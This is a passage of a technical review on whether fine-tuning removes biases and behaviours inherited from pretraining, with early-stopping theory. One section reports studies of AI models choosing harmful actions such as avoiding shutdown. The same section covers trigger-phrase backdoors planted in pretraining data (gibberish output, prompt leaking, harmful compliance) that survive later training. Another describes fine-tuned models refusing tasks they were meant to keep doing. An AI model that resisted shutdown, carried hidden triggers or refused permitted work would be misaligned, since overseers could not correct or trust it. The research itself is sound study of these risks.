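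Inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was hard to see compared with gender, when the fine-tuning data linked the two more strongly, and when the dataset was small. For earrings, the gender network and its control had about equal bias after around 512 pictures, whereas eyebags took around 4,096. Both networks could still be biased at that point, because they could learn a link between gender and eyebags from the fine-tuning data.

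Wang and Russakovsky then changed that link. In their test data, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. They fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available network pretrained without labels, on sets of 1,024 pictures with different proportions of women.

| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | Gap in false positives | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 |
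| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

*Results from Wang and Russakovsky. A negative gap means more false positives for men. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.*

Someone who can't collect new pictures can give more weight to the under-represented ones already in the dataset. This also helped, but less than new pictures did. Reweighting to 40% reduced the gap from −0.45 to −0.17 and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.86.

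These figures overstate how much inherited bias the new data removed. At 20%, the fine-tuning data also associate eyebags with men, so some of the 0.46 gap came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The experiment shows that a modest change in the data can correct the combined bias. The gender network and its controls converged, which is better evidence that fine-tuning can override the inherited part.

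Wang and Russakovsky also studied a second kind of bias, in which the pretraining data leaves out some varieties of an object. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, using 128 pictures. When 10% of those pictures came from Dollar Street, the network's accuracy was 8.4%, against 13.1% for a network pretrained on more diverse images. When 20% did, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%. About 13 more Dollar Street pictures raised accuracy more than replacing the whole pretraining set did, though accuracy stayed low throughout.

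### Where the two image studies agree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion because Salman and colleagues froze layers. Freezing layers explains the yellow square result, but Salman and colleagues also trained all the layers in each of their other cases, and the biases still transferred.

| Inherited association | Fine-tuning data | Layers trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
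| Square and "dog" | No squares | All | Weaker but present |
| Square and "dog" | Squares in all classes equally | Last only | Partly remains |
| Square and "dog" | Squares in all classes equally | All | Removed |
| People and "dog" | No people | All | Remains |
| Men and "old" | All four groups equally | All | Remains |
| Gender and several attributes | Both genders, larger datasets | All | No longer depends on pretraining |

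*The last row is from Wang and Russakovsky and the others from Salman and colleagues.*

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the fine-tuning data. The people and the fence patterns never appeared in the fine-tuning pictures, so nothing in training penalised a network for relying on them. Wang and Russakovsky always included both men and women, with and without the attribute. When Salman and colleagues did the equivalent with the square and let all layers change, the bias disappeared in their study too.

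The association between men and old age doesn't fit this explanation. It persisted after fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures, more than twice as many as it took to remove the bias for eyebags. One possible reason is that age looks different on men and women, which is why Wang and Russakovsky deliberately left it out. If grey stubble is a sign of age only in men, a network can't simply ignore gender when judging age. The pretraining also differed, in that Salman and colleagues' network had learned a biased idea of age itself, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned gender and was then trained on eyebags as a new task. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate for fine-tuning. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

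Both studies measured only the networks' answers, so "removed" here means that the answers no longer rely on the cue. The square detector may still exist but go unused, like the background direction in Fel and colleagues' experiment.

### Exchanging instruction data between language models

A language model's biases are harder to trace because both its pretraining text and its instruction data (examples of requests with good responses) may contain them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two sources by swapping instruction data between two base models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both Tulu-2, the dataset normally used with OLMo, and Flan, the one normally used with T5, using LoRA and three random seeds for every combination. The two models trained on Flan should have similar biases if those biases come from the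 instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

The biases were 32 errors of judgment known from psychology. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to the same question plus a misleading element, and scaled the difference to a range of −1 to 1. This gave each fine-tuned model a list of 32 scores, so the researchers could measure how far apart any two lists were.

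Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groupings. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate. The same pattern appeared in Llama-2 and Mistral models that people outside the study had fully fine-tuned on two datasets.

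Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, two models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than two with the same base. Random seeds also had a visible effect. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged the scores of their three OLMo runs on OLMo's own instruction data, the averages had a correlation of only 0.49 with the original fine-tuned OLMo's scores. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the exchange cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

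The base models showed almost no bias on one test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgment of logic, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Even after the exchange, the direction of the bias in most versions still followed the base model. The models seem to keep a disposition from pretraining that shows only once they have learned to follow instructions, which resembles what Gupta and colleagues found with caving in chat format.

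Itzhak and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to address such biases during pretraining than afterwards. Their experiment only weakly supports that advice, because Tulu-2 and Flan are general-purpose datasets that were not designed to contradict the biases. The people-and-dogs network is the closer comparison, since ordinary fine-tuning data did not counteract that bias either.

### Behaviour planted in pretraining text

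Several groups have put a known behaviour into a language model's pretraining text and tested for it after the usual later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises earlier safety research as showing that behaviours acquired in pretraining are harder to remove through later training than the reverse, but the individual results are more mixed.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four unwanted behaviours in separate models during pretraining, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The models had 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours persisted. Some models still produced gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase, some repeated private parts of their prompts when they saw another trigger, and some favoured one side in certain comparisons. Without the trigger, the models trained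 to produce gibberish answered as fluently as clean models, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

The fourth behaviour was complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. After the later training, the models trained to do this were no more unsafe than clean ones. Safety training contradicts this behaviour more directly than the other three, because its examples pair harmful requests with safe answers. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the trigger often made these models incoherent, and they suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the planted behaviour properly, in which case the later training had less to remove.

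Model size may also affect how much of a bias survives fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on small models with a planted preference for one entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the planted text raised the share of answers favouring that entity by 18.6 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 points after, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. Zhang and colleagues did not see this trend. Their larger models were more vulnerable to prompt leaking, and size made no clear difference to the other behaviours.

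In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in how much pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. Before any fine-tuning, the model with ordinary pretraining text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Extra stories of well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, and extra stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

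All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model with the good examples did so 9% of the time. Most of the advantage from pretraining persisted through more than two million training conversations. But the safety examples in those conversations mainly concerned dangerous or toxic user requests and had little to do with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. Because of this mismatch, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge, their experiment is not a severe test of persistence.

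After the later training, the model pretrained on the bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They did only one pretraining run of each kind, so the reversal may also be partly due to chance.

The subject of the fine-tuning data can affect whether a planted tendency survives, even when that subject seems unrelated to the tendency. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been further trained on 3,000 texts encouraging compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests for help and another on 5,000 programming tasks. On 30 English test questions about animals, the starting model scored 60.2%, the helpfulness model 35.7% and the programming model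 65.2%.

Both runs used early stopping with a patience of three, but their outcomes differed by almost 30 points, so the stopping rule did not consistently preserve or remove the planted values. However, the helpfulness model also lost 11.6 points on a broader test of moral reasoning, so part of its drop probably reflects a general change in how it answers.

Whether programming data protected compassion depended on the kind of training. After reinforcement learning on programming, the model scored 30.3% on the full multilingual test, down from about 44% for the starting model, as calculated from its published scores. With helpfulness data it scored 15.4%. Seawell and colleagues did not test a Llama model without the compassion texts, so their figures cannot show how much of the original 60.2% came from those texts.

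### When two skills share one circuit

When fine-tuning removes an unwanted behaviour, it may also remove something useful, and the order of the pretraining data can affect how often that happens. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string or copying the last. The model had to infer from four worked examples which one to apply to a new string. In the balanced curriculum, both tasks were equally common throughout. In the imbalanced one, 90% of the early problems were of one type, and that share fell gradually to 50%.

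They then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models from the imbalanced curriculum mostly refused only the task they were supposed to refuse. Models from the balanced curriculum also refused many problems from the other task, particularly early in fine-tuning, so stopping at that point would have produced a model that refused too much.

Ablation suggests why. When Bruijns and colleagues mean-ablated the second layer's attention in the balanced models, accuracy fell to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last, so both tasks depended on that attention. In the imbalanced models, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last, which depended mainly on the layer's feed-forward part. Activation patching supported the same conclusions and also showed that refusal training reused the parts that already performed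 the tasks, so a refusal learned for one task spread to the other when both used the same part.

Only 22 of the 100 balanced models learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 imbalanced ones, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable. But across other training settings, models with more specialised circuits also tended to refuse the wrong task less often, including the few balanced models that had developed such circuits. This supports the idea that shared circuits cause models to refuse the wrong task, regardless of what produced those circuits.

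In a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained models on artificial sentences that followed or broke a set of rules, such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". Rule-breaking sentences made up 40% of the balanced data throughout. In the imbalanced data they rose from 5% to 80%, so the total was about the same. After fine-tuning on only rule-following sentences, both groups of models rarely broke the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt set up a rule and asked for the next word, the balanced models still gave more probability to rule-breaking answers than the imbalanced models did. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, and nobody yet knows whether the order of pretraining data has a similar effect in a large language model.

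### Conditions that favour removal

Fine-tuning is more likely to remove an inherited bias if the data contain the feature it depends on. In a linear model, training never changes the response to an input direction that is absent from the data. In a deep network it can, because different features share weights. This may be why the yellow square lost some of its effect even when no fine-tuning picture contained it, but such weakening is unreliable. Developers usually need to know what the cue is before they can include it in the data, and a secret trigger phrase is unlikely to turn up in ordinary instruction data.

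The labels also have to contradict the bias. Adding pictures of people would not help the dog classifier if every person still appeared with a dog. If people appeared equally often with cats, relying on people to identify dogs would cause errors, and training would reduce that reliance. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that the labels need not contradict the bias completely, since eyebags were still more common among men in the data that nearly closed the gap. For language models, the clearest case is safety training that pairs harmful requests with safe answers, which left no measurable trace of planted compliance.

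Finally, training has to be able to change the layers that compute the feature, unless the useful features reach the last layer separately from the unwanted one. In that case, training a new last layer is enough. If the features are mixed, as they seem to have been with the yellow square, the layers below must change too. Fine-tuning on the unwanted behaviour alone can still damage a useful skill that depends on the same components, so the data also need examples of what the model should keep. Bruijns and colleagues took one example in ten from the task they wanted to keep, but this was too few to prevent the early refusals in the balanced models.

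## Why early stopping keeps a model close to its starting weights

Training takes time to remove an inherited bias, even when the fine-tuning data contradict it, and early stopping limits that time. The effect is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. Some neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost like linear models during a short fine-tuning run.

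### How quickly a wrong weight disappears

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model to minimise half the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels. The loss rises steeply in some weight directions and gently in others. The curvature λ of a direction measures this steepness and equals the average squared size of the training inputs along that direction. A cue that takes the value 1 or −1 in every training example has a curvature of 1. If it takes those values in only a tenth of the examples and is 0 in the rest, its curvature is 0.1. (Both figures assume that the cue is uncorrelated with the other inputs, in which case training changes its weight independently of theirs.)

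Let w be the weight along one such direction and w* the value that fits the training data best. The slope of the loss is λ(w − w*), so each step with learning rate ε multiplies the gap between w and w* by 1 − ελ. As the steps become very small, training approaches a continuous process called gradient flow:

dw/dt = −λ(w − w*), which gives w(t) − w* = e^(−λt) (w(0) − w*).

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 300 steps at a rate of 0.01 give t = 3. Rearranging the solution gives

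w(t) = e^(−λt) w(0) + (1 − e^(−λt)) w*.

The trained weight is a weighted average of the starting value and the best-fitting value, and stopping earlier moves it towards the starting value. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the solution for a model that starts at zero, where stopping early keeps the weights small. Starting from pretrained weights only shifts the origin, so stopping early keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values instead of to zero.

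For example, suppose a model inherits a weight of 1 on a cue whose correct weight is 0.

| Curvature λ | Inherited weight left at t = 3 | Time until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 30 |
| 0 | 100% | Never |

Penalizing distance from the starting weights has a similar effect to early stopping. Ridge regression trains to convergence with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which becomes their squared distance from the pretrained values after the same shift of origin. With a penalty strength of 1/t, it keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λt) of the inherited weight. At t = 3, this is 25%, 77% and 100% for the three curvatures. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under ridge regression with this penalty.

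### Fitted noise and inherited error

Early stopping helps because the labels contain noise. The best-fitting value w* is the true value plus an error that comes from the noise in this particular training set. Substituting this into the solution splits the error of the trained weight into two parts:

error at time t = e^(−λt) · inherited error + (1 − e^(−λt)) · noise error.

Within one direction, the share of noise fitted and the share of inherited error remaining always add up to one, so stopping earlier to fit less noise leaves more of the inherited error. With λ = 0.1, stopping at t = 3 fits 26% of the noise and leaves 74% of the inherited error. Training until t = 30 removes 95% of the inherited error but also fits 95% of the noise.

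The trade-off is less strict between directions with different curvature. At t = 3, the model has lost 95% of an inherited error where λ = 1 but has fitted only 26% of the noise where λ = 0.1. Early stopping therefore works well when the unwanted cue is prominent in the fine-tuning data and most of the harmful noise lies in low-curvature directions. If the cue is rare or faint, its curvature is also low, and it remains when training stops.

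Noise also adds the most error in low-curvature directions. In the risk formula of Ali and colleagues, fully fitted noise adds σ²/(nλ) to the expected squared error of a weight, where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the curvature. With σ² = 2 and n = 200, that is 0.01 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 0.1. Suppose 101 directions have a curvature of 0.1, and only one of them has an inherited error of size 1. The total expected squared error is about 1.2 at t = 3 and 9.1 at t = 30. The longer run nearly eliminates the inherited error, but its total error is much larger because it fits more noise in the other hundred directions.

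### Directions missing from the data

With zero curvature, the exponential never falls below 1. Salman and colleagues reach the same conclusion by an argument that does not require squared loss. For a classifier trained with logistic loss on an input x with label y, the gradient is

(σ(w · x) − y) x,

where σ here converts the score w · x into a probability. The gradient is a single number multiplied by the input, and squared loss gives a gradient of the same form. However many steps stochastic gradient descent takes, the total change in the weights is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If a direction v is perpendicular to every training input, w · v keeps its pretrained value at every stopping time, including convergence.

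Such directions always exist when there are fewer fine-tuning examples than inputs. For example, a model with 1,000 inputs and 200 fine-tuning examples has at least 800 independent ones. If a classifier is highly sensitive to one of them after pretraining, it will be exactly as sensitive after fine-tuning. This is why Salman and colleagues expected biases like the one towards the yellow square to transfer.

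The choice of optimiser can weaken this guarantee. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that, early in training, Adam approximately follows the signs of the gradient's entries and ignores their sizes. If the only training input is (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent never changes the model's response to the perpendicular direction (−0.1, 1). A sign-based step changes that response because it moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If an input is exactly 0 in every example, it produces no gradient, so neither method changes its weight.

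### Why the held-out loss may miss the problem

A stopping rule based on held-out loss responds only to errors on the held-out examples. If an inherited cue never appears in those examples, two checkpoints that differ only in their weight on the cue, say 1 and 0, make the same held-out predictions. Their held-out loss is therefore the same, and the rule does not favor the checkpoint without the cue.

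Practitioners usually draw the held-out examples from the same pool as the fine-tuning data, so a cue that is missing from one set is probably missing from the other. Training then doesn't change the cue's weight, and the held-out loss doesn't reveal the error. Adding the cue to the held-out set would reveal the error, but correcting it requires the cue to be in the fine-tuning data as well. In a linear model, if the cue is unrelated to the model's other errors, it adds the same amount to the held-out loss at every checkpoint, so the loss is lowest at the same checkpoint as before.

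Rare cues cause a milder version of the problem. If a cue appears in 10 of 1,000 held-out examples and relying on it adds 1 to the squared error on each, removing that reliance lowers the average loss by only 0.01. If overfitting added 0.02 over the same period, the average loss would rise and early stopping would select an earlier checkpoint. The held-out loss can even rise as reliance on a cue falls, if the cue predicts the label in most held-out examples, as backgrounds do in data with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set.

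### From linear models to networks

For small changes in its weights, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ contains the pretrained weights, θ contains the current ones, and the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. This linearised network is a linear model of the change in weights, with each example's gradient in place of its input. The exponential formula then applies again.

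The overlap between the gradients of two examples,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

is called the neural tangent kernel. It determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the matrix of K values for all pairs of training examples, divided by the number of examples. Because the pretrained weights determine K, pretraining influences both the starting point and how quickly fine-tuning can correct different errors.

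Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this second influence in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained networks on handwritten digits, making some digits much rarer than others, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits, even when most of the new training examples showed those digits. The pretrained kernel also matched the labels of the rare digits less well.

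The kernel also measures how much fine-tuning can change the model's response to a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data, such as the yellow square. If the gradient of a picture with the square overlaps with the gradients of ordinary aircraft pictures, training on the aircraft pictures changes that response, but not necessarily in the right direction.

### A theory of early stopping from a pretrained start

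Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, use the linearised network to explain why two to five epochs of fine-tuning are often enough. They prove that when a wide enough transformer is trained with gradient descent on N examples to predict a number, its behaviour stays close to that of the linearised network. With high probability, stopping at a theoretically optimal time then gives an expected squared error of at most a constant times N^(−1/2), so four times as many examples would halve this bound.

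The optimal stopping time balances an error that shrinks as training continues against one that grows as the kernel drifts from its starting value. The theory also sets an upper limit on the stopping time, which is lower when the pretrained model is already close to the target function. Sun and Raskutti describe the result as roughly a ridge regression on the change from the pretrained weights, the same pull as in the linear case. They set the penalty strength equal to the learning rate times the number of steps, but it should be the reciprocal, as in the comparison by Ali and colleagues, because the pull weakens as training continues.

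The proof assumes bounded inputs and labels, noise that rarely takes extreme values, a smooth activation function, and a kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalues. It also assumes that the pretrained model's initial errors on the new task are moderate. The most important assumption for inherited components is that the difference between the pretrained function and the target function is a combination of the kernel functions K(·, xᵢ) at the fine-tuning inputs xᵢ.

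In a linear model, this last assumption means that the pretrained weights are already correct in every direction that the fine-tuning inputs lack. It therefore rules out the inherited errors that are permanent by Salman and colleagues' argument. Sun and Raskutti adopt it for the convenience of avoiding an extra error term, and it doesn't weaken their explanation of short training runs. But their bound can't support a claim that stopping at the right time removes unwanted components, because it assumes that the components hardest to remove are absent.

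Pretraining in the proof also differs from real pretraining. The pretrained weights stay close to their random initial values, at a distance that shrinks as the network gets wider. This means pretraining hardly changes the kernel and does not build new features, as real networks do when they develop detectors for fur or negation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this lack of feature learning among the main limits of linearised networks, since fully nonlinear networks can provably learn some functions from fewer examples by finding the relevant features.

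Sun and Raskutti fine-tuned GPT-Neo-1.3B to test their theory, which predicts that a task needs fewer examples when the eigenvalues of its kernel fall off faster. They estimated a decay exponent β for each task from 100 examples. The predicted error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β+1)), where N is the number of training examples. Among the classification tasks, β was 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for detecting paraphrases and 0.51 for textual entailment. As predicted, the models performed best on the reviews and worst on entailment. The ranking of three regression tasks also matched the prediction.

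However, the theory explains little of the difference between those tasks. It predicts that ten times as many examples would reduce the error by a factor of 3.6 for the reviews and 3.2 for entailment. But the model was close to its best accuracy on the reviews with fewer than 500 examples, while it learned entailment slowly and never became as accurate. Much of that gap probably reflects how hard the tasks are. The experiments also don't test early stopping itself, because Sun and Raskutti chose every stopping point with a held-out set and never compared shorter and longer runs.

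### When fine-tuning stops being nearly linear

Whether real fine-tuning resembles the linearised network depends on the task and the training. Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, phrasing each task as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. They checked whether the linearised network reproduced the effect of fine-tuning and whether the gradients stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions.

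The thresholds were generous, since the linearised network had to achieve only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change on average by up to twice their original size. One task that still failed was sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80% accuracy and the kernel method 56%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the model has to change more when a prompt does not resemble the pretraining task.

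The kind of training makes a larger difference in the more recent models that Nguyen and colleagues examined. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare the output probabilities of six fine-tuned language models with those of their linearised versions. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for the two trained with supervised fine-tuning. The kernel also changed much more under supervised fine-tuning. These results do not contradict those of Malladi and colleagues, because the supervised runs taught long chains of reasoning, a much larger change than learning to sort film reviews from a few dozen examples.

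A model can depart from nearly linear behaviour even when most of its weights are unchanged. The supervised model with the divergence of 17.9 had 69.5% of its weights unchanged, while a reinforcement-learning model with a divergence of only 0.06 had 53.8% unchanged. The linear approximation can also fail with longer training, as it began to when Nguyen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

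When the curvatures change during training, e^(−λt) no longer predicts how much of an inherited component is left. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result that still holds in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. With squared loss, the distance from the pretrained weights after training for time t is at most Ct, where C depends on the model's initial error on the new data and on how sharply its outputs can respond to changes in its weights. Stopping sooner therefore lowers the limit on how far the weights can move, even in a nonlinear network. The proof requires the outputs' sensitivity to the weights to stay bounded near the pretrained weights, and a small distance in weights does not guarantee that a component keeps its role.

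### Weight decay can remove what the data leave alone

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This adds a second pull, towards zero. With decay strength μ, the linear equation becomes

dw/dt = −λ(w − w*) − μw.

If the data have no component in a direction, λ is 0 there and the solution is w(t) = e^(−μt) w(0), so the inherited weight decays towards zero even though no example contradicts it. A variant called L2-SP replaces the decay term −μw with −μ(w − w(0)), which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values instead.

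| Curvature λ | No decay | Decay towards zero | Decay towards pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 55% | 77% |
| 0 | 100% | 74% | 100% |

*Share of an inherited weight left at t = 3 when its correct value is 0 and the decay strength μ is 0.1.*

If the fine-tuning data never exercise a useful inherited skill, decay towards zero shrinks its weights at the same rate as those of an unwanted cue. L2-SP pulls both sets of weights towards their pretrained values, however long training lasts. With λ = μ = 0.1, half of the wrong weight remains at convergence.

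Weight decay during fine-tuning is often too weak to remove much of what pretraining left. AdamW, a common version of Adam, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting at every step. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.2%. Image networks often use higher learning rates, and *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found that ordinary decay usually reduced the overall size of the networks' weights more than L2-SP did. But many layers feed into a normalisation step that cancels uniform shrinkage, so a component loses influence only if its weights shrink relative to the others.

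With LoRA, ordinary weight decay has the opposite effect on inherited components. It shrinks the adapter matrices B and A but not W₀, so the layer's combined weights W₀ + BA move back towards W₀. A developer who increases weight decay to remove an inherited bias would therefore be preserving it.

A strong penalty on distance from the pretrained weights can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA and such a penalty. On a grammaticality test, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at about 80%. A penalty of 50 reduced the distance to 0.28 and accuracy to 75%. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) reports the same difficulty with strong L2-SP penalties and proposes applying the penalty only when a condition on the current update holds.

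Over very long runs, weight decay may also change which features a network learns. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) links weight decay to a late shift away from kernel-like training in networks that start to generalise long after fitting their training data. The clearest examples involve tasks such as modular addition, and it's unclear whether a fine-tuning run of a few epochs would reach that stage.

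## Inherited false features at the best possible stopping time

Sun and Raskutti's theory uses a linearised network that cannot learn new features, and its bound assumes that the hardest inherited errors are absent. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) covers both feature learning and these errors, but only for a much simpler network. In their model, stopping at the best possible time keeps out new irrelevant features but can leave irrelevant features inherited from pretraining.

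### A network with one path per feature

The task is sparse regression, which means predicting a number from d features when only s of them matter. For example, a clinic might have 10,000 measurements per patient, of which 50 help to predict blood pressure. The labels of the n training examples are

y = Xβ* + noise.

Each row of X holds one example's features, and β* lists the correct weights, which are zero for irrelevant features. Declèves and colleagues draw the entries of X independently from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that each feature's column has a length of about 1. The noise in each label is also Gaussian, with variance σ²/n.

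A diagonal linear network writes each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, or β = u ⊙ v for the whole list. Each feature passes through its own u and then its own v, and the network adds up the results. Its predictions are linear in the features, but its training is not, because the gradient for uᵢ contains vᵢ and vice versa. Under gradient flow,

dβᵢ/dt = 2√(βᵢ² + μ²) · gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is how fast the loss would fall if the weight βᵢ increased. The constant μ is half of uᵢ² − vᵢ², the imbalance between the two layers, which training doesn't change.

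The square root makes large weights change faster than small ones. If μ is 0.0001, a weight of 1 changes 10,000 times as fast as a weight of 0 under the same gradient, which gives inherited features a large advantage over features the network has not yet learned. If μ is much larger than the weights, the square root is nearly constant, and the network trains like a linear model with exponential decay.

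Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights β⁰. The true support is the set of features with non-zero weights in β*, and the pretrained support is the set with non-zero weights in β⁰. Comparing them gives two counts:

- f₀ is the number of inherited false features, which are in the pretrained support but irrelevant to the new task.
- m is the number of true features that are either missing from the pretrained support or in it with the wrong sign.

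Suppose features 1 to 5 matter and the pretrained model uses features 1 to 4 and feature 9, with the wrong sign on feature 4. Then f₀ is 1 (feature 9) and m is 2 (features 4 and 5).

### Why keeping an inherited feature costs nothing

When there are fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it chooses the one closest to β⁰ by a particular measure of distance. For a single weight, this distance is

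D(β, β⁰) = φ(β) − φ(β⁰) − φ′(β⁰)(β − β⁰),

which is the gap at β between a curve φ and its tangent at the pretrained value. When μ is tiny, φ(x) is close to λ|x|, where λ = ½ log(1/μ). Its slope is then close to λ · sign(β⁰) if the pretrained weight is non-zero, and exactly 0 if the pretrained weight is 0. Substituting these slopes and dividing by λ gives the limiting penalty on each weight:

- |β| outside the pretrained support
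- |β| − sign(β⁰)β inside it

The pretrained size drops out of the second line because sign(β⁰)β⁰ equals |β⁰|.

A final weight of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty if the feature is new. If the feature is inherited, it adds nothing when the pretrained weight was positive and 1 when it was negative. The penalty is the same for useful and irrelevant features, so it does not favor removing an inherited false feature whose weight keeps its sign. The size of the pretrained weight affects only a smaller correction, which becomes negligible as μ shrinks. Even that correction is lowest when the weight keeps its pretrained value.

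### The path, one feature at a time

The penalty describes only the end of training, but early stopping depends on the path. As μ approaches zero, the path becomes a series of jumps, between which the weights stay fixed. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes this path for networks that start near zero. Between jumps, the weights are at a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. Declèves and colleagues extend the description to networks that start from pretrained weights.

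Time is measured as τ = t/λ, and each feature has a dual variable q between −1 and 1 that adds up the pull on the feature over time. The value of q is roughly the size of the feature's weight on a logarithmic scale. With μ = 0.0001, q = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 0.005 and q = 1 to a weight of 0.5, so a feature has almost no effect on predictions until q is close to 1 or −1.

The path follows a short algorithm:

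1. Set q to the sign of the pretrained weight for inherited features and to 0 for the rest.
2. Refit the weights by least squares. A feature with q = 1 may have a positive or zero weight, one with q = −1 may have a negative or zero weight, and all others must have zero weight.
3. Hold the weights fixed while each q changes at a rate equal to the pull on that feature, until one of them reaches 1 or −1.
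4. Return to step 2, unless no pull remains or a stopping rule ends the run.

The algorithm is easy to follow by hand when the feature columns are at right angles, so that XᵀX = I. This requires at least as many examples as features. If b = Xᵀy, the pull on feature i is bᵢ − βᵢ, and the features do not affect one another. The case below has 400 examples and σ = 1, so noise shifts each entry of b by about 0.05. Its useful features have a correct weight of 1, and for simplicity their entries of b contain no noise.

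| Feature | Pretrained sign | b | Starting q | Weight after first refit | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, inherited | + | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Useful, missing | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | Enters at τ = 1 |
| Useful, wrong sign | − | 1 | −1 | 0 | Enters at τ = 2 |
| Irrelevant, new | None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Enters at τ = 20 |
| Irrelevant, inherited | + | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | None |
| Irrelevant, inherited | + | −0.05 | 1 | 0 | Returns with negative sign at τ = 40 |

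*A worked example of the algorithm. Each feature that enters takes a weight equal to its value of b.*

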